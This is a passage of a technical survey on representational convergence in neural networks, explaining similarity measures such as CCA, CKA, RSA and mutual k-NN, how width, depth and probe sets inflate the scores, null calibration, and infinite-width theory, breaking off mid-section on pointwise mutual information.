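# How architecture, scale, data and objective affect representational convergence

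## Networks, representations and the measures used to compare them

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to organise the same inputs in similar ways. A neural network is a stack of layers made up of units, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the layer below. Training adjusts the weights of the connections between units (the network's parameters) until the network does its task well. The numbers a layer produces for a given input form a vector, which is the network's representation of that input at that layer. Representational convergence drew wide attention after *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks of many kinds are converging on one shared representation as they become more capable.

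When two image networks receive the same thousand photographs, a layer of network A might turn each photograph into 512 numbers, while a layer of network B turns it into 768. Stacking these vectors as rows gives a 1,000 × 512 matrix X for A and a 1,000 × 768 matrix Y for B. Rows with the same index represent the same photograph, but columns with the same index record units that have nothing else in common. It is therefore not obvious what it would mean for X and Y to be alike.

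Training does not fix the order of the units in a layer, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the network's computation unchanged. A layer of 96 units has 96! orderings, roughly 10<sup>150</sup>. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested how closely two networks could be matched by reordering units alone. They trained the same image classifier from four random starting points, reaching accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Some first-layer units had near-perfect matches, but for others the best match correlated at only about 0.3.

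When Li and colleagues required each unit to have its own partner, the weak matches often became much worse. They speculated that one network might, for example, represent human faces with six units and another with five. The sixth unit would then have no counterpart, even though both layers may hold the same information about faces. If so, unit-by-unit matching understates the similarity, and a measure has to compare whole layers.

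### Four factors

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list architecture, data, task and learning rule as the ingredients of a deep learning system. Work on convergence usually treats size separately from the rest of the architecture and calls the task the objective, so the four factors are architecture, scale, data and objective.

Architecture is the layout of the computation. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, applying the same pattern detectors at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and mixes them by attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the patches themselves. For sequences such as text, a transformer attends to all earlier tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps only a running state. A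 state-space model such as Mamba also keeps a fixed-size running state, with an update rule simple enough to make training on long sequences fast. In *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) varied architecture by training convolutional networks, vision transformers and a newer type, Fourier neural operators, from scratch on biological images. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports differences within one family, with similarity scores between recurrent networks clustering by the type of recurrent architecture on each of three tasks.

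Scale covers width (units per layer), depth (number of layers) and the total number of parameters, which rises with both. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) varied depth by repeating the layers of a small convolutional network two, four or eight times. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) varied width by adding filters to each layer.

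Data means the number and content of the training examples. Huh and colleagues' collection of vision models, for example, includes 49 ResNet-18 networks, which are small convolutional networks, all trained with the same objective but each on a different dataset, some of photographs and some of synthetic images. The training data is distinct from the probe set, which is the set of inputs that researchers feed to two trained networks to compare them.

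The objective is the quantity that training improves. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, sort vision models into three groups by objective:

- Supervised models predict labels that people have attached to images.
- Self-supervised models make their own targets out of unlabelled images, for instance by matching two altered views of one picture or by filling in a part that training has hidden.
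- Image-text models, also called language-supervised, learn to match pictures with their captions. CLIP is the best-known.

Most language models have a single basic objective, predicting the next token.

The learning rule, including settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), also affects the representations a network learns. When Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical layout with varying learning rates and random initial weights, the networks fell into five distinct clusters. If these settings vary along with the architecture, scale, data or objective being studied, they add a fifth variable to the comparison.

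### Agreement with another network, and settling within one run

In this literature, "convergence" can mean that separately trained networks represent the same inputs similarly (cross-model convergence) or that a layer in one network approaches its final state during training (within-run convergence). *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) reported within-run convergence from the bottom up, with the layers nearest the input reaching their final form first.

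Morcos and colleagues measured convergence both within a training run and across models. They compared a layer at many points in training with the same layer at the final step, and found that parts of the representation kept changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. They also trained groups of five networks from different random initialisations and compared the finished networks with one another. Neither result implies the other, since two networks can each stabilise early but with different representations.

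Cross-model convergence can mean that two trained models are similar, or that models become more similar as training time, size or benchmark performance increases. A single similarity score, however high, is evidence only for the first claim. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis is about the second, so testing it requires a series of models ordered by one of these variables.

### What a measure should ignore

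Since the order of the units is arbitrary, every sensible measure has to ignore it. How much more to ignore is a real choice. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, organise the field by the changes to a representation that leave a measure's score untouched. Three of these changes matter most here:

- A rotation (more exactly an orthogonal transformation, which includes reflections and reorderings of units) turns the whole cloud of input vectors rigidly. All distances and angles between inputs survive.
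- Uniform scaling multiplies every number by the same constant. Angles survive, and distances keep their proportions.
- An invertible linear map may stretch some directions and squeeze or shear others. It destroys no information, but in general it preserves neither distances nor angles.

Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure that also ignores invertible linear transformations. The next layer begins by multiplying the representation X by a weight matrix W. If A is any invertible matrix, replacing X with XA and W with A<sup>−1</sup>W leaves the network's output unchanged, so perhaps the measure should treat X and XA as equivalent.

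Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against measures that ignore all invertible linear maps. The first is a theorem. When a layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, an invertible linear map can turn any full-rank representation of those inputs into any other, so such a measure must give them all the same score. The later layers of Li and colleagues' classifiers have 4,096 units, so a probe set of a thousand photographs easily meets this condition. The second argument is that stretching a representation changes what the network would learn next, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks from different random starts also tend to agree on which directions those are, and a measure that ignores stretching misses that agreement.

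### The measures

Below, X has n rows and p<sub>1</sub> columns, Y has n rows and p<sub>2</sub> columns, p<sub>1</sub> is the smaller width, and each column has mean zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible over the probe set. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with those already found, and so on:

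$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\ Yv_i), \qquad \text{mean CCA} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i$$

The plain mean counts a direction that carries almost no activity as heavily as one that carries most of it. Raghu and colleagues' SVCCA deals with this by first discarding the directions of least variance, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the total, and running CCA on the rest. Projection-weighted CCA, from Morcos and colleagues, keeps all the directions but replaces the mean by a weighted one, in which the weight measures how much of the original activity a direction accounts for:

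$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle Xw_i,\ x_j\rangle|$$

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the activity of A's j-th unit over the probe set. In an artificial test that mixed known amounts of shared signal and unshared noise, the plain mean increasingly underestimated the shared part as the noise grew. Projection weighting did best, followed by SVCCA.

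Two other measures compare networks without matching units or directions. They compute how similar every input is to every other within each network, then compare the two resulting tables. Both tables have a row and a column for each input, so they can be compared even though the networks have different units. The method came from neuroscience, where, as *Representational geometry* explains, it removes the need to decide which neuron in one brain corresponds to which in another.

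Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists:

$$\text{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}\big(d_X(i,j),\ d_Y(i,j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j$$

For a thousand photographs, each list of pairwise distances has 499,500 entries. The choice of distance determines which changes to a representation affect the RSA score. With Euclidean distance, rotation and uniform scaling don't affect it. The original version of RSA used the correlation between two inputs' activity patterns instead of a distance, and rotation can change that correlation.

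Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products. In its linear form,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks as if it compared units with units, but it equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their inner product in A times their inner product in B. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives the geometric reading: CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred similarity matrices. Kornblith and colleagues also showed how it relates to CCA. Linear CKA resembles CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the variance that they explain in the two networks, so a few dominant directions can decide the score.

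Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mutual k-NN) discards most of this information. For each input it takes the k closest other inputs in each network, N<sub>X</sub>(i) and N<sub>Y</sub>(i), and counts how many appear in both sets:

$$\text{mutual } k\text{-NN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means every input has the same neighbours in both networks, and 0 means no input has any neighbours in common between them. Researchers commonly scale each vector to length one beforehand, as in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), so the closest vectors are those separated by the smallest angle.

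| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same directions survive the cut |
| Projection-weighted CCA | no | yes | no |
| RSA (Euclidean distances) | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| Mutual k-NN (angles) | yes | yes | no |

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a check on such measures using ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained from different random starts. A measure passes if a layer in one copy scores as most similar to the layer at the same position in another copy. Accuracy was 99.3% for linear CKA, 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA and 1.4% for mean CCA, a result that did much to make CKA the default. But on transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure they tried passed. The check also assumes that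 layers at the same position should match best, which is reasonable for copies of one network but less clearly so for networks of different designs.

### Five inputs by hand

This example uses five pictures and k = 2. Each network has a single unit to keep the arithmetic easy, so a representation is a position on a line and closeness is distance along it.

| Picture | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
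|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 4 | dog, horse | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| dog | 1 | 5 | cat, horse | cat, car | 1 of 2 |
| horse | 3 | 0 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 of 2 |
| car | 7 | 7 | truck, horse | dog, cat | 0 of 2 |
| truck | 8 | 11 | car, horse | car, dog | 1 of 2 |

The shares are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, and their average, the mutual 2-NN score, is 0.5. With so few inputs, random neighbour lists would also score 0.5 on average. The order within a list makes no difference, as the horse example shows. Jaccard similarity, a related measure, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that appear in either list instead of by k, and gives 0.4 for the same lists.

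On these ten positions, mean CCA is 0.68, linear CKA is 0.47, and RSA (using an ordinary correlation between the ten pairwise distances) is 0.31. So a score of 0.5 from one study cannot be compared with a 0.5 from another that used a different measure.

If the horse in B moves from 0 to −1000, mutual k-NN stays at exactly 0.5, because the horse is still not a close neighbour of any other input and its own nearest neighbours are still the cat and the dog. Linear CKA falls from 0.47 to 0.02, because the horse's distance from the other inputs now accounts for nearly all the variance in B. Mutual k-NN measures local similarity, which is agreement on which inputs are close neighbours, while linear CKA measures global similarity, which is agreement on the whole layout.

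Huh and colleagues chose the local measure because, they argued, it may not matter whether two models agree on the exact distance between things as different as an orange and Bill Gates. They also report that they tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, so they knew this result when they chose the local measure. They also define an intermediate measure, which is CKA restricted to pairs that are near neighbours in both networks. It becomes ordinary CKA as the neighbourhood grows to include the whole probe set.

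An image model and a language model cannot take the same input, so researchers compare them using captioned pictures. Row i of X is the image model's vector for picture i, row i of Y is the language model's vector for its caption, and the formulas stay the same. Researchers also have to choose which layers to compare. Ciernik and colleagues took one standard layer near the output of each vision model, while Huh and colleagues, in their image-text comparisons, scored many pairs of layers and kept the highest score.

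### Why released models tangle the factors

Developers don't choose architecture, scale, data and objective independently. Image-text models, for example, end up with the largest training sets because the web has enormous numbers of captioned pictures, whereas labels usually need annotators. This makes it hard to isolate each factor's effect with the easiest method, which is to download a few dozen models, score the similarity of every pair and see which factor predicts it.

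Ciernik and colleagues document how training objective and training data overlap in 64 vision models. Only image-text models had training sets in the largest size class. Every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, was supervised, and no image-text model was trained on either that collection or the smaller ImageNet-1k. If image-text models turn out to resemble one another more than supervised models do, the cause might be the captions or the quantity of data. No statistical adjustment within those 64 models can fully separate these explanations, because that would require an image-text model trained on ImageNet, and the set has none.

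Huh and colleagues' 78 vision models have a similar problem. Seventeen are vision transformers, ranging in size from "tiny" to "giant" and trained with labelled images, self-supervision or captions. Apart from one untrained network, the other 61 are convolutional networks trained by self-supervision on smaller or synthetic image sets. The two groups therefore differ in architecture, scale, data and objective all at once.

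An effect can also disappear when the mix of models changes. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compares vision models with human behaviour rather than with each other, but the same problem applies to comparisons between models. Vision transformers at first seemed to match people better than convolutional networks. The difference vanished when only recent architectures were compared, since many of the older convolutional networks gain less from very large datasets. Training method and dataset size were also strongly correlated in this set of models, so the analysis could not determine which of them mattered. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* describes it as an open question which factors make representations recur across a large and varied set of models.

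The measures also introduce a confounder, because a network's width and depth can change a similarity score by themselves, as *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) notes.

### What each kind of study can isolate

Studies of the measures come first for that reason. They use cases with a known answer, such as shuffled or random data, to find out how much of a score reflects the networks. Mathematical theory can isolate a factor perfectly by assumption and prove that two networks must agree under stated conditions, but real networks may not meet those conditions.

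Training experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed provide the best evidence about causes. They need a lot of compute because every condition requires its own networks, preferably with several random starts of each, so most use small networks and small datasets. Comparisons of architectures, such as convolutional networks with vision transformers or transformers with state-space models, come close to this standard when the training data and objective match, although different architectures tend to train best with different settings.

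Checkpoint series, which are copies of a network saved at intervals during training, show when similarity appears and in which layers. Within a run, however, elapsed time, data seen and performance all rise together. Surveys of released models cover large systems that nobody will retrain for an experiment, but in these surveys, too, several factors vary together. Capability trends, which order models by a benchmark score, are also limited because capability depends on architecture, scale, data and objective, and a trend alone is not enough to identify which of these is responsible.

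Comparisons of behaviour test whether similar representations go with similar outputs. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two networks with different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference, but that two networks with the same outputs may also have quite different representations.

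## How similarity scores can mislead

Several common similarity measures give scores above zero to networks with nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Chance similarity rises with the width of the layers (the width confounder) and with the number of layers researchers search for the best match (the depth confounder). Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so raw scores can rise with model size even if size does not make the models more alike.

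### Chance similarity grows with width

The simplest case is pure noise, where X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. Each matrix has n rows (inputs) and d columns (units). The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squared entries of Y<sup>⊤</sup>X. There are d<sup>2</sup> entries, each a sum of n products of independent numbers. Each entry averages zero, but its square averages n, so the numerator is about nd<sup>2</sup>.

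In the denominator, X<sup>⊤</sup>X has d diagonal entries. Each is a sum of n squares, so it is close to n and its square is close to n<sup>2</sup>. The remaining entries, roughly d<sup>2</sup> of them, behave like those of Y<sup>⊤</sup>X and contribute about n each. The squared entries of X<sup>⊤</sup>X therefore add up to about dn<sup>2</sup> + d<sup>2</sup>n, or nd(n + d). The same holds for Y, which gives

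$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, the chance score is 0.2 at width 256, 0.5 at width 1,024 and 0.8 at width 4,096.

Some similarity scores compare two layers by comparing their tables of inner products between inputs. In a layer of width d, the inner product of an input with itself is about d, while that of two different inputs is only about √d in size. In a very wide layer, the diagonal entries are therefore much larger than the rest, and two such tables look alike whatever the inputs were.

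Gröger and colleagues also prove that the inflation persists when two networks share a signal. If half the variance in each layer comes from a common signal and the other half is noise unique to that layer, linear CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With n inputs and layers of width d, it is about (n/4 + d)/(n + d), which rises towards 1 as the layers widen.

| Width (1,024 inputs) | Linear CKA, nothing shared | Linear CKA, true value 0.25 | Mutual 10-NN, nothing shared |
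|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Mutual k-NN behaves differently because its calculation doesn't use width. If the networks are unrelated, an input's k nearest neighbours in B are a random draw from the n − 1 other inputs, so each of its neighbours in A has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them, or about 0.01 for k = 10. Researchers can also keep k the same throughout a study, whereas d is set by the architecture.

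In Gröger and colleagues' noise experiments, projection-weighted CCA scores approached their maximum once layer width reached the number of inputs. SVCCA scores hardly changed, because SVCCA first reduces each layer to a few directions, and RSA scores stayed near zero.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for the chance score between layers of unequal width, which amounts to the geometric mean of the two layers' separate chance scores. By this formula, an image model of width 768 and a language model of width 4,096 would score about 0.59 on 1,024 unrelated inputs.

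Real layers are less extreme than noise, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. The derivation still works if d is replaced by the effective width, (Σλ<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>/Σλ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>, where λ<sub>i</sub> is the variance along the i-th principal component (the components are perpendicular directions, ordered by variance). The effective width can be far below the number of units. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding random noise to a representation raised its ordinary CKA score, perhaps because noise spreads the variance over more directions and so increases the effective width.

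The effect appears in trained networks. Gröger and colleagues compared vision transformers within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, on the same 1,024 images. The score a pair could reach by chance rose with the two models' combined width (correlation 0.88). DINOv2's larger models are also deeper, but the test used only the last layer, so a search over layers can't explain the result.

### Searching for the best pair of layers

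Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they commonly compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. Two models with L<sub>A</sub> and L<sub>B</sub> layers have M = L<sub>A</sub>L<sub>B</sub> pairs, and each additional pair is another opportunity to get a high score by chance.

Suppose that a pair's chance score exceeds its mean μ by t or more with probability at most exp(−t<sup>2</sup>/2σ<sup>2</sup>), where σ sets the size of the fluctuations. The probability that at least one of the M pairs does so is at most M times as large. That bound only becomes small once t passes σ√(2 log M), and it leads to

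$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant C. The argument does not need the layers to be independent.

This growth is slow. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, but √(log M) only rises from 2.2 to 2.8. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. But the bound assumes that all pairs have the same mean, and in a real network some layers have higher chance scores than others. A search for the highest score will tend to pick those layers, which may inflate the result more than the larger number of pairs does.

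### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to measure the chance score on the data at hand. The procedure, null calibration, goes as follows:

1. Compute the score for the real pairing, including any search over layers.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in model B, so that A's vector for a cat might now sit beside B's vector for a bridge. Use the same shuffle for every layer of B, and recompute the score exactly as before.
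3. Repeat this K times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
4. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the real one, and take the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the threshold τ. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201.
5. Rescale the real score s so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

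Shuffling destroys only the correspondence between the two models, leaving each model's width and internal geometry unchanged. In the table above, the thresholds would lie just above 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. Rescaling then brings the inflated scores of 0.40, 0.63 and 0.85 back to about 0.25, the true value.

Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum can make unrelated networks look similar. With 144 unrelated pairs and α = 0.05, about seven would exceed their thresholds by chance, and taking the maximum would select one of them. The maximum needs its own null distribution, which means repeating the whole search after every shuffle. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, and therefore the effective number of independent comparisons. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks with 2 to 128 layers, scores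 calibrated pair by pair still rose with depth, while scores calibrated on the maximum stayed flat.

The shuffling method assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the models were unrelated, any pairing of the inputs would be as likely as the real one. A probe set of 1,000 frames from ten videos would break this assumption, because frames from the same video resemble each other in almost any model. Restricted shuffles, which move frames only within a video or move whole videos together, account for this resemblance.

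A score above chance is also weak evidence of convergence. All 204 pairs of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues tested scored above chance on both global and local measures. Two models could do so just because both separate indoor from outdoor scenes. The size of the calibrated score and any trend in it are more informative. Calibration weakened the link between similarity and capability for CKA but not for mutual k-NN.

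Debiased CKA also corrects the inflation by removing its source, the contribution of each input's similarity to itself. Gröger and colleagues found that it closely matches their calibrated version of CKA. Murphy and colleagues used both ordinary and debiased CKA to compare two convolutional networks with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures. Ordinary CKA increased through the layers even after they shuffled the brain data, and for magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head, real and shuffled data scored the same. Debiased CKA gave zero for shuffled data. For real data, it found a small similarity with functional MRI and none with magnetoencephalography.

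Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual debiased estimate can instead be far too low when an experiment records only a sample of the neurons. This is less of a worry for artificial networks, where every unit is available.

### A few directions can decide the score

A score well above chance can still fail to reflect most of what a layer represents. Suppose two networks each have two uncorrelated directions of activity, with variances 9 and 1. The first direction is perfectly correlated between the networks, and the second is not correlated at all. Linear CKA squares the variances, so it is 81/(81 + 1), or 0.99, while mean CCA is 0.5. If the second direction carries the information a task needs, the CKA score does not reveal that the networks differ in it.

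In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. CKA could get close to 1 before the adjusted data contained the task information present in the recordings. Angular Procrustes, a measure based on the best rotation of one dataset onto another, captured the low-variance directions much earlier. For one set of recordings, the score needed before a decoder could recover 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure, so there is no general threshold for a "good" score.

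Language models show the same dependence. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the top three principal components largely determine the CKA between nearby layers of a model.

Mutual k-NN avoids the problem by discarding distances, but this makes its disagreements with CKA hard to interpret. Gröger and colleagues read them as a difference between local and global similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the measures also differ because only CKA depends on the distances themselves. The paper introduces a global measure without that dependence. It joins all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of n − 1 links with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two models share.

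Agreement between image and language models on the minimum spanning tree remained after calibration. Both this agreement and agreement on neighbours weakened when You and colleagues also required the shared links to have similar lengths. Models may therefore agree on which inputs belong together at every scale and disagree mainly about how far apart they are. However, the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the total, so the measure is less global than it sounds.

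### The choice of inputs

The probe set can change a score as much as the choice of models. *Back into Plato's Cave* compares DINOv2 with a language model, OpenLLaMA. Their mutual k-NN score at k = 10 was 0.135 with 1,024 candidate neighbours and 0.008 with 15 million, both far above chance. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the set and may only be pictures of the same broad kind, whereas ten out of 15 million are very close matches. "Local" similarity on a thousand inputs is therefore still quite coarse. When k grew in proportion to the set, the score stayed stable.

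Similarity scores also depend on the individual inputs. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the representations of 1,024 Wikipedia images from four large, differently trained vision transformers into the best common alignment. An image's dispersion is the average distance of its four representations from their consensus position. The researchers then compared the vision models with language models given only the captions. Image-text similarity was up to twice as high for images with low dispersion as for those with high dispersion.

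Dropping the quarter of images with the highest dispersion raised similarity for every pairing of vision and language models, and dropping the quarter with the lowest lowered it. Both remaining sets had 768 images, so set size can't explain the difference. It is still unknown what the low-dispersion images have in common. Because dispersion is an absolute distance, some may score low only because they lie near the centre of every model's layout.

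### Linear structure and the effect of width

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that wider models may really be more alike. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents an input as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute the input has. In slightly simplified notation, their model is

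$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X)\odot M(X)) + \eta(X)$$

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes input X has, and it is the same for every network. M(X) lists the weight a particular network gives each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are that network's attribute directions, and η(X) is noise from limited training.

The inner product of two inputs then has three parts. The first reflects the attributes they share, the second arises because the attribute directions are not quite perpendicular, and the third is noise. A wider layer can fit directions closer to perpendicular, which shrinks the second part and brings the networks closer to their shared structure.

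To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 representations from models of up to 4 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In wider models, the dictionary directions were closer to perpendicular but the original vectors were not, which Bangachev and colleagues take as evidence against Gröger and colleagues' explanation of the width effect. But the two explanations are compatible. Shuffling shows directly that chance similarity rises with width in real networks, and the similarity left after calibration could still rise for the reason Bangachev and colleagues give.

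They also used regression to relate the similarity of all 435 pairs to the models' size, width, depth, training data, release year and modality. For language models they always used the middle layer, because searching for the best-matching layer would give deeper models more chances to score high. Text-text pairs scored higher and image-text pairs lower. Scores were also higher when both models were recent and when both were trained on a lot of data. They do not single out width or depth, though a regression on released models cannot cleanly separate the two.

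They also found that subtracting each model's average vector raised similarity for nearly all pairs and measures. Text models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones, as the noise term would predict, even when the comparison was limited to single-token words or to one part of speech.

### What a score must come with

Before a similarity score can support a claim about architecture or scale, it needs:

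- the chance score for the same layers and inputs, from shuffles that repeat the whole procedure, including any search over layers;
- the number of inputs, the layer widths, the value of k and any centring, since each can change the result;
- a second measure that gives more weight to low-variance directions or ignores distances;
- results on more than one probe set;
- a reference score, such as that of two copies of one network trained from different random starts;
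- a comparison in which only the factor in question varies, because calibration removes only chance similarity.

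## What mathematical theory predicts

No theorem shows that the networks now in use must converge. Existing proofs cover simpler cases, such as infinitely wide layers, networks without nonlinearities, or only the last layer of a real model. They are still useful for identifying exactly what has to hold for two networks to agree.

### Very wide networks

The inner product of two inputs' representations in a layer is a sum over the layer's units, and in a wide layer the average over units barely depends on the random draw of the weights. For example, if a layer has n units with random Gaussian weights, and two inputs of length one have an inner product of 0.5, each unit contributes a random amount with mean 0.5. The average is then 0.5 with a typical error of about 1.1/√n, which is 0.11 for 100 units and 0.011 for 10,000. Two wide layers drawn independently therefore have nearly the same table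 of inner products, although their units do not match.

That describes untrained layers. How training affects the table depends on the parameterization, the rule that sets how the initial weights and the learning rate change with width. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classified these rules for fully connected networks and proved that every rule under which training is stable and changes the network's output leads to one of two limits.

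In the "lazy" limit, the change in each unit's activity shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The output still changes because many small changes add up, but the table of inner products stays as it was before training. In the feature-learning limit, the changes in activity do not shrink, and the table adapts to the data. Simon and colleagues explain that the main step towards this limit is to scale down the final layer's weights by 1/n instead of 1/√n, which makes the weights change more during training. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the analysis to adaptive optimisers such as Adam and finds that the lazy limit leaves the table unchanged there too.

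Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, describe a feature-learning network entirely through such tables, one for each layer and pair of moments in training. At infinite width, the tables depend on the architecture, the data and the training settings, but not on the random draw of initial weights. Two infinitely wide networks that differ only in that draw should therefore reach a linear CKA of 1.

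Lazy networks should end up just as similar to each other, but only because wide random networks of the same design are already similar before training. High similarity between two trained copies is therefore weak evidence that training made them similar, unless untrained copies are less similar. A lazy network may also have learned very little. In Yang and Hu's experiment with word vectors, the lazy network's vectors for US cities and states were essentially random, while the feature-learning limit separated the two groups.

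Real networks have finite width, and Yang and Hu's results assume that training time does not grow with width. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) note in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* that networks with the feature-learning parameterization behave like their infinite-width limit at realistic widths. They also divided the network's output by a constant γ. Increasing γ moves training from lazy to strongly feature-learning. Above some value of γ, networks of the same design learned similar functions and similar internal representations. Comparisons therefore also have to hold the strength of feature learning fixed, at least below that value.

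Neither limit implies that two architectures agree, since each architecture has its own limiting table. Even a single architecture can have several limits. As depth grows, each layer's contribution has to shrink, and Simon and colleagues report that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions depending on whether it shrinks as 1/depth or 1/√depth.

### Three arguments for a shared representation

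Huh and colleagues offer three arguments that do reach across architectures. These are hypotheses, not theorems.

The multitask argument is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, because each training example and objective adds a constraint. This is plausible for functions, meaning mappings from inputs to outputs, but less clear for representations, because a network can compute the same function with many different hidden-layer representations. Even if fewer representations are adequate, they are not necessarily more similar, since they could fall into two distant groups.

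According to the capacity argument, a larger model is more likely to be able to express an optimal representation, if one exists, so large models of different designs can converge on it while small ones reach different approximations. The argument holds only if there is a single optimum, or at least if the models' objectives have similar optima. But a larger model can also express more of the alternative representations that fit the training data equally well.

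The simplicity argument is meant to address those alternatives. Deep networks tend towards simple fits, either because of explicit penalties such as weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, or because of how gradient descent works. Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency strengthens with size. But it can make two architectures converge only if the same solutions are simple for both. At least in the lazy limit, where theorists can calculate which functions a network favours, those functions depend on its architecture.

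### When similarity equals co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also propose what the shared representation might be. In their idealised world, discrete events happen in sequence, and a model sees each event through an observation such as a picture or a sentence. A contrastive learner receives two observations and has to tell whether they occurred close together or were drawn independently. By Bayes' rule, the best possible score is the logarithm of the odds. If the learner uses the inner product of its two vectors as the score, then at the optimum

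$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where P(x<sub>a</sub>, x<sub>b</sub>) is the probability that the two observations occur close together, and c is a constant. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI). If two events each make up 10% of observations and 4% of nearby pairs consist of one followed by the other, their PMI is log(0.04/0.01), or about 1.4. If they were independent, it would be 0.

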